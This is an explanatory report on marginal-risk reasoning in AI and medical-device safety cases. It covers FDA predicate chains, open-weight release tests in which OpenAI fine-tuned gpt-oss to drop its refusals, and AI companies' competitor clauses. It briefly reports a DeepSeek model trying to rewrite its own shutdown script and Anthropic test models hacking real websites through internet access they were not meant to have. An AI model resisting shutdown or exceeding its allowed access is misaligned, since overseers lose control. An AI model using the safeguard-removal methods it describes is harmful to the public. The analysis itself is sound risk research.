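The FDA has a reasonable reply to much of this. According to the American Hospital Association (2018), then FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb said that nearly 20 per cent of 510(k) clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old, and added, "That doesn't mean the products are unsafe." He was concerned instead that such devices might not be improving.

The FDA first considered publishing a list of devices that relied on old predicates. After public comment, it decided that age was a poor guide, because an old implant may have decades of supporting evidence, while newer software is more likely to have modern security features. In 2023 draft guidance, the agency instead advised manufacturers to choose predicates that were tested by well-established methods, perform at least as well as expected, and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.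 This is good advice, but it is not binding, and the FDA still lists the final version as "under construction".

The review also involves more evidence than the word "equivalence" suggests. FDA Law Blog's *Possible Major Changes to 510(k) Program Ahead* notes that manufacturers once submitted a short comparison and now often submit a thousand pages or more of data and test results. The FDA also can't refuse a predicate that the law allows. A researcher quoted by ScienceBlog said of recalled predicates that "this is not an FDA issue", because only Congress can change the rule.

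*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* estimates that 12.6 per cent of devices from the 510(k) route have a recall within nine years, compared with 32.0 per cent of those with premarket approval. For Class I recalls, the most serious kind, the figures are 0.9 and 5.8 per cent. Premarket approval is for the most dangerous products, so these rates don't show which route makes devices safer. But they do show that serious recalls of 510(k) devices are rare, so the 6.4-fold increase is an increase on a small number.

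### AI devices cleared by comparison

Most medical AI in the United States reaches patients the same way. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, counted 168 such devices authorised in 2024, 159 of them through the 510(k) route. Of the 141 different devices cited as main predicates, 50 did not use machine learning. The median predicate was 2.2 years old. At that pace, a line of devices can go through four or five generations in a decade.

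The task can change from one device to the next in a chain of predicates. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) found that this happened frequently in radiology, where most medical AI is used. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* identifies three AI devices for intensive care whose predicates were for different conditions, parts of the body or types of scan. An algorithm's accuracy on one kind of scan is weak evidence of its accuracy on another, even if a regulator considers products for the two kinds similar.

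So far, recalls offer only limited support for the fear that these chains are producing dangerous devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports recalls for 60 of 950 AI devices, or 6.3 per cent. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls in total, of which 43.4 per cent came within a year of clearance, about double the usual share for 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Early recalls point to problems that testing before clearance might have found, which explains them more directly than slow accumulation does.

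Recalls also count only the problems that somebody notices. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that an August 2026 study of 1,357 AI devices found that researchers had evaluated only three for effects on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The research team added that this "is not proof the FDA is asleep", since the agency also receives reports that the public can't see. But without outcome data, nobody can tell whether the fifth generation of a device is safer than the first.

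### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

A chain of hip implants accumulates one kind of risk, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, asks whether many different harms from AI could accumulate until civilisation collapses. Under this accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Most writing about AI catastrophe instead assumes a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system that pursues the wrong goal and takes over.

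The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Years of AI-generated misinformation have left people unable to agree on basic facts. Governments use AI for mass surveillance, automation has eliminated many jobs, and hackers exploit household devices. None of these developments threatens civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust official information riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and they drift into wars.

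Each disruption makes society less able to withstand the next, so the increases in risk compound rather than simply add. Suppose, with invented figures, that a continent-wide blackout would at first have a 0.1 per cent chance of leading to collapse, and that each of ten disruptions raises this chance by half of its current level. After all ten, the chance is about 5.8 per cent. An assessor who measured only the immediate damage from each disruption would miss this increase, because the harm appears only when a blackout happens.

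Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of disruption from COVID-19 showed. This explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the real world is this complex, and calls for a network of bodies to monitor different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

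The scenario is a thought experiment, and the paper leaves the probabilities to future work. The scenario's final shock is also so large that one could reasonably call it decisive. The more useful lesson for a safety case is that a release can do harm by using up a society's capacity to recover, and a comparison of direct damage alone will count that harm as zero.

### When risks decay

All these calculations can be too pessimistic, because defences improve. Users learn to recognise a scam, developers repair flaws, and regulators withdraw bad products. Kasirzadeh draws accumulating risk as a zigzag to allow for partial recoveries.

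If each release raises risk by a fraction g and defenders then remove a fraction d, the level after n releases is

Rₙ = R₀ × [(1 + g)(1 − d)]ⁿ

With g still at 5 per cent, the outcome depends heavily on d:

| Risk removed after each release | Risk after 20 releases, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|
| None | 2.65 |
| 3% | 1.44 |
| 5% | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.50 |

Risk can also level off. If each release adds a fixed amount of risk instead of a percentage, and defenders remove a tenth of the total each time, a total that starts below ten times the fixed amount never rises above that level.

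Evidence from medical devices gives this objection some support. In the 35,176-device study, devices whose most recent predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls, possibly because manufacturers had more time to find and correct faults in the older designs. Poor designs may also be abandoned, leaving better ones for others to cite. The three abandoned hips in the ASR XL's chain of predicates show that this filter can fail.

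A developer that relies on decay in a safety case therefore needs to measure it. The total risk rises if 3 per cent is removed after each release but falls if 5 per cent is, and few organisations know their figure that precisely. The developer also needs to ask whether the improvement would have happened without the release. If better mail filters would have halved a firm's losses, but a new assistant keeps them at their old level, the total looks stable even though it is twice what it would have been without the assistant.

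Repairs also have to reach the versions people use. A developer can update a model on its own servers in an afternoon, but a hospital may keep an old device for years. Some harm can't be repaired. Revoking the Drift tokens stopped further theft but didn't recover the stolen data, and patients with a failed ASR XL needed another operation.

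## Releasing model weights when similar models are already public

A developer that releases a model's weights can't fix or recall the copies people download, so it has to judge the danger before release. Developers often do this by comparing the model with similar ones that are already public. Researchers have worked out this version of the marginal risk argument in more detail than any other, and some developers have published the tests behind their decisions.

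### Six steps for assessing an open release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing how much open-weight models add to a particular kind of deliberate misuse:

1. Identify the threat. The assessor states what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out and who that person might be, since a lone hacker has fewer resources than a government.
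2. Describe the existing risk. People sent phishing emails long before anyone could download a language model.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws against distributing certain images.
4. Give evidence of the added risk. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds little, and a mail filter may catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. They may improve their defences, sometimes with the help of the same models.
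6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

The assessor describes the baseline in steps 2 and 3, measures the difference from it in step 4, and in step 5 considers whether that difference will last. The assessor can also compare open release with a more restricted option, such as offering the model only through the developer's own service. The assessor then has to check how well the service's safeguards work instead of assuming that a closed model is safe.

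Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. The studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence for step 4, the added risk. The biological weapons study, for instance, showed that language models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but that information was already on the internet.

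Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a study can be incomplete without being wrong. An incomplete study fails to show that open models add risk, but it doesn't rule it out. In a safety case, the developer has the burden of proof, so it can't use gaps in its critics' research as evidence that a release is safe. Those gaps have been slow to close, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the additional risk of open-weight models, compared with closed ones, as unclear.

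Kapoor and colleagues then worked through two kinds of misuse themselves and reached opposite conclusions:

| Step | Finding software flaws | Sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers or governments look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already had automated search tools | People already used photo editors and face-swapping software |
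| Existing defences | Layered security, repairs, rewards for reporting flaws | Removal of images by online platforms |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Several real incidents with identifiable victims |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same tools | Hard to stop people running the models, easier to remove specialised versions and images |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them | Models already released will stay in use |
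| Added risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The judgement about software flaws also assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. That was reasonable in early 2024, but models have since become far better at hacking, so an assessor has to check the assumption before reusing the conclusion.

### Why photo editing was not an equal substitute

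A simple version of the marginal risk argument fails in the case of sexual images. People had long used Photoshop to put someone's face on a sexual image. Kapoor and colleagues also cite a 2020 report that people had used a bot on the messaging service Telegram to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. A developer could have argued truthfully that its image model made no new kind of harm possible.

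But the model changed who could cause the harm, and how easily. Someone with technical knowledge can fine-tune an open model, or train it further, to produce sexual images of a particular person. Once that version is available, people with no photo-editing skills can use it. The developer of a closed image model can block such requests, but users of an open one can easily remove the block.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people have the skill and patience to make such images by hand, and each makes two a month. A fine-tuned model then lets 20,000 people make ten a month each. The total rises from 2,000 images a month to 200,000, although every one of them was possible before. The model is not a true substitute for making the images by hand, because it attracts new attackers, takes less effort to use and works on a larger scale.

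The images people had already made don't reduce the added harm either, because each new image can harm another person or harm the same person again.

Kapoor and colleagues based their judgement on incidents up to early 2024, so it can't show what share of today's images comes from open models. Later experience does support their assumption that released models would stay in use. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, people discovered only after the release of the open-weight image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 that it could generate child sexual abuse material. Copies kept circulating after the model was eventually withdrawn.

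Many image models can run on a phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues thought that stopping people from obtaining them was generally infeasible. They recommended action against the websites that distribute specialised versions and against the images. These measures reduce the harm but depend on platforms that the models' developers don't control, and people can still share images through encrypted channels.

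### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had often reported how reliably a new model refused harmful requests, but refusal rates are little evidence of what an attacker could do after training the refusals away. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how a team at OpenAI acted as the attacker and tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking.

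The team imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. The team then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired answers, to teach gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, the team then trained the model on specialist questions and gave it a web browser. For hacking, the team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player exploits a weakness in a computer system to find hidden text.

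In biology, the team compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that textbooks rarely cover | Similar to Kimi K2 | One point higher |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
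| Long answers about biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three | Lower |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory instructions | Significantly better | Lower |

The non-profit SecureBio also worked with OpenAI on four outside tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what people could already download, but would not substantially advance the frontier.

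In hacking, the team compared gpt-oss only with o3, which scored at least as well on every test. Specialised training helped gpt-oss very little. None of the models completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional-level exercises. That many attempts could be practical on an attacker's own computer but would be hard to hide on a victim's.

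Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release the model. OpenAI also considered possible threats and the available safeguards, so the comparison was only part of the case.

Comparing gpt-oss with o3 supports an absolute safety claim. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. If gpt-oss is weaker than o3, it should be below that level too. The comparison with open models supports the marginal claim that attackers would gain little beyond what they could already download. OpenAI made that comparison for biology but not for hacking.

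Models can be close to one another in capability and also close to a dangerous level, so comparing gpt-oss with existing models left little room for error. Fine-tuned gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on the outside biology tests, and OpenAI was already treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance on the test of practical knowledge.

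Wallace and colleagues don't specify how large a lead over other open models would have counted as substantial, so readers can't tell what result would have stopped the release. They also didn't fine-tune the rival models, so those models' scores understate what an attacker could get from them. But this error made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is the direction in which a developer should prefer to err.

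### What happens after release

Releasing a model's weights may add little risk if an equally dangerous model is already on thousands of computers. But the developer can't undo the release if its comparison of the two models missed something.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the developer has overlooked an ability that would cause £1 million of extra harm a month. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, and the developer notices the ability and withdraws the model after a month, the expected harm is £20,000. If people keep using downloaded copies for three years, it is £720,000. A developer therefore needs stronger evidence for the same comparison if it releases the weights than if it offers the model as a service.

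Developers can gather that evidence by releasing a model in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.3, whose Chinese developer, Z.AI, helped to write the framework. Selected security organisations tested the model first, and others then got access through an online service. Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, and it could have stopped the release at any earlier stage.

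Modification is harder to allow for because the developer can test only the methods it knows. OpenAI's team acknowledged that its training data were limited and its software tools fairly simple, so its "worst case" was an estimate for August 2025. An attacker in 2027 can apply better methods to the same weights. In the earlier experiments, for example, Llama improved by training on answers from a model that did not exist when Llama was released. Rival open models will benefit from new methods too, but nobody knows whether they will benefit equally.

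Only one group needs the skill to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, because it can share the modified model with everyone else. Hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should therefore count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured ability than a hosted one. By that standard, being "slightly weaker than o3" is less reassuring for gpt-oss than for a model on OpenAI's servers.

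Tse and colleagues consider removing hazardous material from the training data one of the most durable mitigations, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. But a user can still supply the missing information through a search tool. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss, and the model did about as well in biology as one would expect from its general ability, which suggests that partial removal achieves little.

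Test scores also leave out how easy a model is to use, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. This includes cost, which can differ greatly between models with the same score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares costs on hacking tasks that two models both solved every time. At advertised prices, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could pay for about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

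A model's size can instead limit who is able to run it on their own hardware. Inkling, an open-weight model from the US company Thinking Machines Lab, needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips even when compressed, according to the company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026). Few people have such a machine at home, though anyone can pay another company to run the model for them.

### How each release becomes the next baseline

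Developers and government evaluators now routinely compare new open models with earlier open releases. Thinking Machines Lab did this when it released Inkling in July 2026. The company tested versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed, employed four outside organisations, and concluded that the model would not add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The published benchmarks make this plausible. On one test of practical computing tasks, Inkling scored 63.8 per cent, while the earlier open model GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 per cent.

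Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls such a finding "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. This fills part of the gap OpenAI's team acknowledged a year earlier.

In the same month, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, used GLM-5.2 as a baseline for Kimi K3, which they tested shortly before its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking a month earlier, had reached step 11. The leading US closed models averaged 28.5.

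Kimi K3 looks weak beside the closed models but much stronger than the previous open one. The comparison with the open model is more informative for a decision about releasing weights, because the evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which the public can't do. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks with its safeguards on.

Moonshot uploaded the weights four days after the assessment appeared, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Before the upload, a new open model that reached step 17 would have been six steps ahead of the baseline. Afterwards, it would only match the baseline, so its developer could report no added risk for an ability that had counted as a clear advance in July.

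Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI foresaw this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of releases gradually raises open models to a dangerous level without any obvious jump. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains a similar warning. The think tank that counted the modified versions of gpt-oss adds, in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, that OpenAI relied on a shifting baseline and its own internal rules, without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

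DeepSeek has since written the moving comparison into a policy, which it published on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three levels, which DeepSeek applies separately to hacking, chemical and biological dangers, manipulation and loss of control:

| Level | Ability in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
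| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against fixed "red lines", further mitigation and testing, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

This design has two strengths. An average score can't hide a danger in one area, and DeepSeek will test models without the filters that protect users of its website. In an outside evaluation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the filters and 12 per cent with them.

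However, the boundaries between the levels will move. A model just above the strongest open model is at L2, but if a less careful company releases a better open model, the same model drops to L1 and no longer needs the red-line analysis. Progress in closed models can also move a model from L3 to L2. According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, DeepSeek's assessments must cover both the marginal and the cumulative contribution to risk. DeepSeek will therefore at least have a record that can help it notice the trend.

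### The case for comparing

Without a comparison with what is already available, an assessor can blame an open model for every harmful fact it repeats, including those that anyone could find with a search engine or in a library. Comparison also shows where effort can help. For sexual images, applying the six steps showed that specialised models and the sites that share them are better targets than image models in general.

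A moving baseline can also be partly justified because defences improve over time. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and repair flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. An ability that would have been dangerous to release in January may be less dangerous to release in July if defenders have repaired those flaws.

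An assessment of harm alone would miss the benefits of open weights. Security teams can run a model on their own machines and adapt it without sending confidential data to another company. Researchers who study a model's internal workings often need the weights. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an online essay, argues that open models at the level of ability it considers reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because they support safety research outside the AI companies and make the public more aware of what AI can do. The essay also acknowledges that the same access could help outside researchers make AI more capable in general.

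The six steps include some of these benefits, because step 5 covers defensive uses of a model. But Kapoor and colleagues say their framework is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model, since it doesn't weigh the benefits of openness against the added risk or consider what is lost by withholding one. The framework also covers only known kinds of misuse.

A developer that also cites the benefits of a release has to measure them against the same baseline as the risks. If the release gives attackers almost nothing new because similar models are already public, it may also give defenders and researchers little, since they can download those models too. It may still help them by being cheaper to run, easier to adapt or better in a neglected language. Some of these advantages would also help an attacker, so a developer that counts them as benefits has to include them in the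 comparison of risk as well.

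## Company policies that compare risk with competitors' models

Several of the largest AI companies have written comparisons with competitors into their safety policies, which set out in advance what safeguards a company will use as its models become more dangerous. Some of these clauses let a company weaken its safeguards, or go ahead with a model it would otherwise hold back, if a rival has been less careful. Thirteen organisations had published a safety policy by October 2025. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit, found that at least six of them took competitors' models into account, openly or by implication: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

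### Three versions of one policy

Anthropic's policy has the longest history, and how it accounts for competitors' models has changed twice. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required safeguards, and promised to pause training or delay a release if the safeguards for the next level weren't ready. One criterion for the third level was that a model would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with the risk that already existed with search engines and textbooks.

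This baseline could change, so Anthropic could move a model back down a level if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. But a footnote excluded the effects of other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". The fact that another company's model poses a catastrophic risk, Anthropic wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially after consulting governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as possible.

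The second version, from October 2024, allowed much more. As Anthropic worded the clause in May 2025, it might lower its safeguards if another company had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

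The same document still measured chemical and biological danger against the online resources of 2023. Anthropic was using two baselines, a fixed one to decide how dangerous a model was and a moving one to decide how well to guard it. This is more honest than letting the first baseline move, because the danger is still recorded. But the clause didn't require Anthropic to prove that the rival's safeguards were weaker, or to keep its own stronger than the rival's. It also allowed Anthropic to act on a forecast that the rival would pass the threshold.

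Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call it the most significant update so far. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. The July 2026 text (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower once one considers "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

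If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis, it has to disclose four things:

1. what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
2. how this comparison affected its assessment of risk
3. the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or developing more capable ones
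4. what it did to make the public aware of the risks and to encourage regulation

A risk report normally needs approval from Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. If the marginal analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the policy, must also approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

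| Version | Role of rivals' models | What Anthropic could do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Excluded from the baseline | Loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency | Consult governments and explain the reasons publicly as far as possible |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | A possible reason for weaker safeguards | Lower its required safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
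| 2026 | A possible reason for going ahead | Continue although the industry-wide risk is high | Make four disclosures, with approval by the board and the trust if the comparison plays a major role |

The 2026 rules open the marginal risk argument to more scrutiny than the 2025 clause did, because outsiders can check a published comparison and a board that has to approve one can refuse. But the duty to disclose applies only if Anthropic itself judges the industry-wide risk to be high, and the policy doesn't define "a major role".

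The word "unavoidably" is also accurate only from Anthropic's point of view. Anthropic can't prevent other companies from taking risks, but those companies could choose not to take them. If each company describes the others' risks as unavoidable, they can all use that as a reason to go ahead.

Anthropic says its earlier policy committed it to acceptable levels of absolute risk "without regard to" what other developers did. That is true of the 2023 text, but the 2025 text already let Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to a rival. Even so, critics had understood the older versions as firm promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. A promise to pause has little value if the company can withdraw it before it takes effect. However, Anthropic did announce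 the change openly, and it says the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second risk report under the new policy in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less sure of it.

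These are ratings of absolute risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi welcomes that the report also considers the marginal risk, given that other companies' models exist. A company that can defend an absolute rating of "low" doesn't need to point to a rival, because the rating would hold even if the rival's model were perfectly safe. The comparison becomes important when the company can no longer defend that rating.

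That could happen fairly soon. The report covers an internal model, Model 2, which Anthropic has no current plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in its models' abilities.

Tests that have become too easy to register improvements are also unreliable for comparing competitors' models. If two models both score 98 per cent, one could still be far more capable than the other on harder tasks. An assessor who turned to marginal risk because absolute risk had become hard to measure would be relying on the same tests.

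Comparing risk with competitors' models also helps the leading company least. thezvi thinks Model 2 is probably the best model in the world. If so, Anthropic can't argue that attackers or careless users already have an equally capable model from another company. It could argue only that a competitor will catch up soon, which is a prediction rather than a measurement of the baseline.

### OpenAI's conditions and the other companies' clauses

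OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, had no clause about competitors. The version of April 2025 added a section called "marginal risk". It applies if another developer releases a system that reaches OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level of capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards in that area, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did.
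- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2025 clause, which accepted a forecast and set no minimum. But the last condition alone would allow a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 harmful requests and a rival's stop 50. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 51 and still be more protective than the rival, although 49 harmful requests in 100 would succeed instead of one. Only the condition about overall risk would rule this out, and the framework doesn't define what counts as a meaningful increase in that risk.

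Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September 2025, but it still says it may lower the security around a model whose abilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. This is one of the better uses of the marginal risk argument, because the security protects a model's weights from theft, and a thief gains little by stealing weights that closely match weights anyone can download.

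According to Williams and colleagues, the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act appears to let a company compare its models with open ones when it decides how well to secure them. It is less clear whether a company may use the same comparison for safeguards against harmful behaviour.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, an attacker could use either, so neither would reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with existing tools, and Amazon gives internet search as an example.

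### Three things a company has to establish

Anthropic and OpenAI justified their 2025 clauses by arguing that weakening their own safeguards would add little to total risk once a rival had none. Williams and colleagues break this argument into three steps and find serious problems with each.

First, the company has to show that the rival's model has passed the danger threshold. Companies struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. A rival's model is harder to assess. OpenAI could download the open models it compared with gpt-oss, but a company usually can't get a closed model without its safeguards. It may have to rely on the rival's own publications, which can be incomplete or exaggerate what the model can do.

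The more rivals a company assesses, the more likely it is to overestimate the risk from at least one of them. Suppose there are ten other models, none of which is dangerous, and the company has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly judging each one to be dangerous. If the mistakes are independent, it has a 40 per cent chance of making at least one. A single mistake is enough to trigger the clause, even if the company assesses the other nine models correctly.

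The next step is to show that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards. A company may keep some safeguards secret so that attackers can't study them, and it may apply others before release, for example by filtering the training data. Two companies can also use different methods that work equally well. An outsider who sees no sign of a safeguard could easily conclude there isn't one.

A company that can miss problems in its own systems, despite full access to the records, is unlikely to judge a competitor's safeguards reliably from outside. The August 2026 risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company hadn't noticed earlier. thezvi also describes an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.

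Finally, the company has to show that weakening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. It needs to decide how large an increase is "meaningful", or "small" in Anthropic's wording, and which safeguards it could relax without exceeding that amount. Neither company's framework explained how it would do this.

Errors in these steps are likely to be biased. Safeguards cost money and can delay a release, so a company under commercial pressure has a reason to overestimate its own safeguards and underestimate its rivals'. If it mistakenly keeps a safeguard, it loses some time and revenue, but if it mistakenly drops one, it puts other people at risk.

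### When misuse really would stay constant

For deliberate misuse, the third step can succeed only if attackers would use the rival's model instead. Williams and colleagues question whether attackers would know about that model and could easily switch to it. They also think attackers would probably gain something by using both models.

Suppose 100 people want a model's help with an attack. A little-known company has released a model that would help them, but only 20 of them have heard of it. The other 80 try a famous chatbot with the same abilities, which refuses. If the famous company lowers its safeguards to match its rival's, the number of people who get help rises from 20 to 100. Its decision multiplies the harm by five, even though an equally capable and unguarded model was already available, because more people know about its chatbot.

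The effort of switching models can have the same effect. Moving from one chatbot to another usually takes a few minutes, but setting up an open-weight model may require special hardware and some technical skill. A malicious user who already has an account with the famous company may therefore never do it.

This kind of comparison is reasonable in some fields. Williams and colleagues mention virus research, where one more laboratory may add relatively little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories operate under strict regulation, so somebody has at least considered whether the baseline risk is acceptable. By contrast, an airline would be very unlikely to persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because more passengers had died on a competitor's flights.

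### Accidents and loss of control

The argument about misuse depends on an attacker choosing one model over others, but nobody makes that choice in an accident. For example, a person whose mental health deteriorates after long conversations with a chatbot did not choose it for that purpose, and might not have suffered the same harm with a competitor's product.

Accidents therefore tend to increase with the number of people exposed. Suppose, with invented figures, that weak safeguards lead to serious harm for one user in 100,000 each year and strong safeguards reduce this to one in a million. A careless company has 10 million users, and a careful one has 200 million:

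| Careful company's safeguards | Harmed by the careless company's model | Harmed by the careful company's model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Lowered to match the rival's | 100 | 2,000 | 2,100 |

The total rises sevenfold, even though the careful company has only done what its rival was already doing. A clause that lets a company match the weakest safeguards in the industry is especially dangerous when the company with those safeguards is small.

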